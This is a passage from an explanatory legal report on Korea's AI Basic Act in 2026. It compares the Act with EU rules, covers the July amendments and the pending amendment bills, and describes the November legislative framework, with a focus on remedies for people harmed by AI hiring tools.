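The applicant might have more to rely on if the employer were a public body. At a September 2026 meeting of administrative lawyers, speakers argued that officials should use AI only if they can explain its decisions and people can object to them (Park Jong-jin, 2026, *"공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야"*). At the time, the government was planning AI agents that would offer people welfare benefits without waiting for them to apply.

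### The comparison with Europe

The European Union has since adopted the delay the Commission proposed during the consultation on Korea's decree. Lee Kwang-wook of Hwawoo wrote in August 2026 that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring systems, would apply from December 2027. The duties to tell people they are talking to a chatbot and to label AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

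A vendor that sells the same hiring tool in both markets therefore already has duties in Korea, though the ministry is not yet enforcing them, and will not have the corresponding duties in Europe for another year. Europe will then be much stricter. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules, while a Korean fine of 30 million won would cost a large company less than the legal advice needed to avoid it.

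The difference is smaller for victims. Park Shin-uk points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't expressly give individuals a remedy either, and looks for one in national law, including the German rule that lets people demand an end to interference with their rights. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

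The EU's new product liability directive goes further than Korean law by treating software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software would have a better claim under the directive than under Korean law. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool would not, because neither law covers a lost job opportunity by itself. Adopting the European definition of a product would therefore not be enough to solve the problem of hiring tools in Korea.

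### The amendments of July 2026

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect, passing the changes on 30 December 2025. The government promulgated them on 20 January 2026. Some changes, such as the reorganisation of the national AI strategy committee, applied from 22 January. The rest applied from 21 July, as did an amended decree.

The changes promote AI and do not add to the penalties. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes them based on the draft decree published in May. Public bodies must give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, and an industry association confirms which products qualify. Lee Kwang-wook warns companies not to confuse this confirmation with the ministry's separate confirmation of high-impact AI. Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission, and ministries can request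 money from a state venture capital fund for AI start-ups.

Another change requires the state to let "AI-vulnerable groups", people who have difficulty using AI products, take part in making policy, and allows it to pay some or all of their costs. The draft decree included disabled people, people aged 65 or over, farmers, employees of small firms outside the Seoul region, and jobseekers. The state can therefore help a jobseeker pay for an AI service to write an application, but the Act still gives that person no claim if another AI service misreads it.

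Companies had hoped for different changes. On the day the changes took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that industry was still raising concerns about the criteria for high-impact AI, one of its main complaints in spring 2025.

### Nine bills in six weeks

Lawmakers filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Ahn Se-jun's (2026) article *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* describes eight of them and reports that by 7 August seven of the nine had gone to the Assembly's science and ICT committee and the other two were open for public comment.

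Three bills are about security. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in other systems on a user's behalf. Operators would have to define in advance what an agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The bill could also help a claimant in a civil case, who could cite the written limits that an agent had exceeded. Chae Hyun-il, also a Democrat, proposes compulsory security reviews, access controls and protection against data leaks when public institutions use AI.

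Lee Hun-gi's bill would state in law that companies may use data that is not personal information to develop and train AI. This would help with data that the Personal Information Protection Act doesn't cover, though developers would still need to consider copyright.

Two bills would change the labelling rules. Kim Woo-young's bill would exempt content where AI only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would have developers add a machine-readable mark and the companies offering the service add a visible one. Ahn's proposal is more useful because it gives each company a task it can perform. It also addresses, at least for labelling, CCIA and Sangchul Park's complaint that the law fails to distinguish between the companies in a supply chain.

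The last two bills would protect more people. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would extend high-impact AI to systems that greatly influence how companies manage or assign work to employees and others who provide labour. Lee Keun-woo of Hwawoo already thought the existing category might cover promotions, and Jeon's bill would remove some of that doubt. The other bill would add children and teenagers to the AI-vulnerable groups and require policies to prevent harm to them. None of the eight bills would give an injured person a right to damages.

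### The November plan

By then the number of AI bills had itself become a problem. Lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in the 29 months to 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term. Kim (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the national AI strategy committee adopted a "Korean AI Legislative Framework" on 6 November to keep ministries' laws consistent. Park Jong-jin (2026) adds in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that demand for new rules was coming from fields including medicine, defence, manufacturing and education.

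The framework has four principles. Ministries should build on the AI Basic Act and amend existing laws before proposing new ones. Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, should get their own legislation. Rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. The government should legislate quickly if misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights that existing laws can't deal with. The committee also allowed for separate laws where industry needs them quickly, as with AI data centres.

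Jo (2026) reports in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* that Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the aim was to let companies predict the rules and the public feel safe. Hong (2025) had already warned in *인공지능기본법의 제정에 따른 개인정보보호법과의 관계에 대한 공법적 고찰* that AI and data protection rules could overlap or contradict each other. In January 2026, Choi Kyung-jin called the Act's entry into force "the first step in a phased process of amendment" in a Financial News article by Lee Gu-soon (2026). The article also listed copyright and competition law among the laws needing adjustment.

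The committee will check whether ministries follow the framework, but members of the Assembly can still file any bill. If members follow it too, the two labelling bills have better prospects than those that add duties for agents or workplace AI. A separate AI liability law like the one proposed in 2023 also looks less likely. An amendment to the Product Liability Act would fit the framework better, and could cover software by changing one definition. At the same meeting, the committee set up seven task forces and planned to start them at the end of November. Their subjects range from cyber resilience to superintelligence, but none deals with compensation for people harmed by AI.
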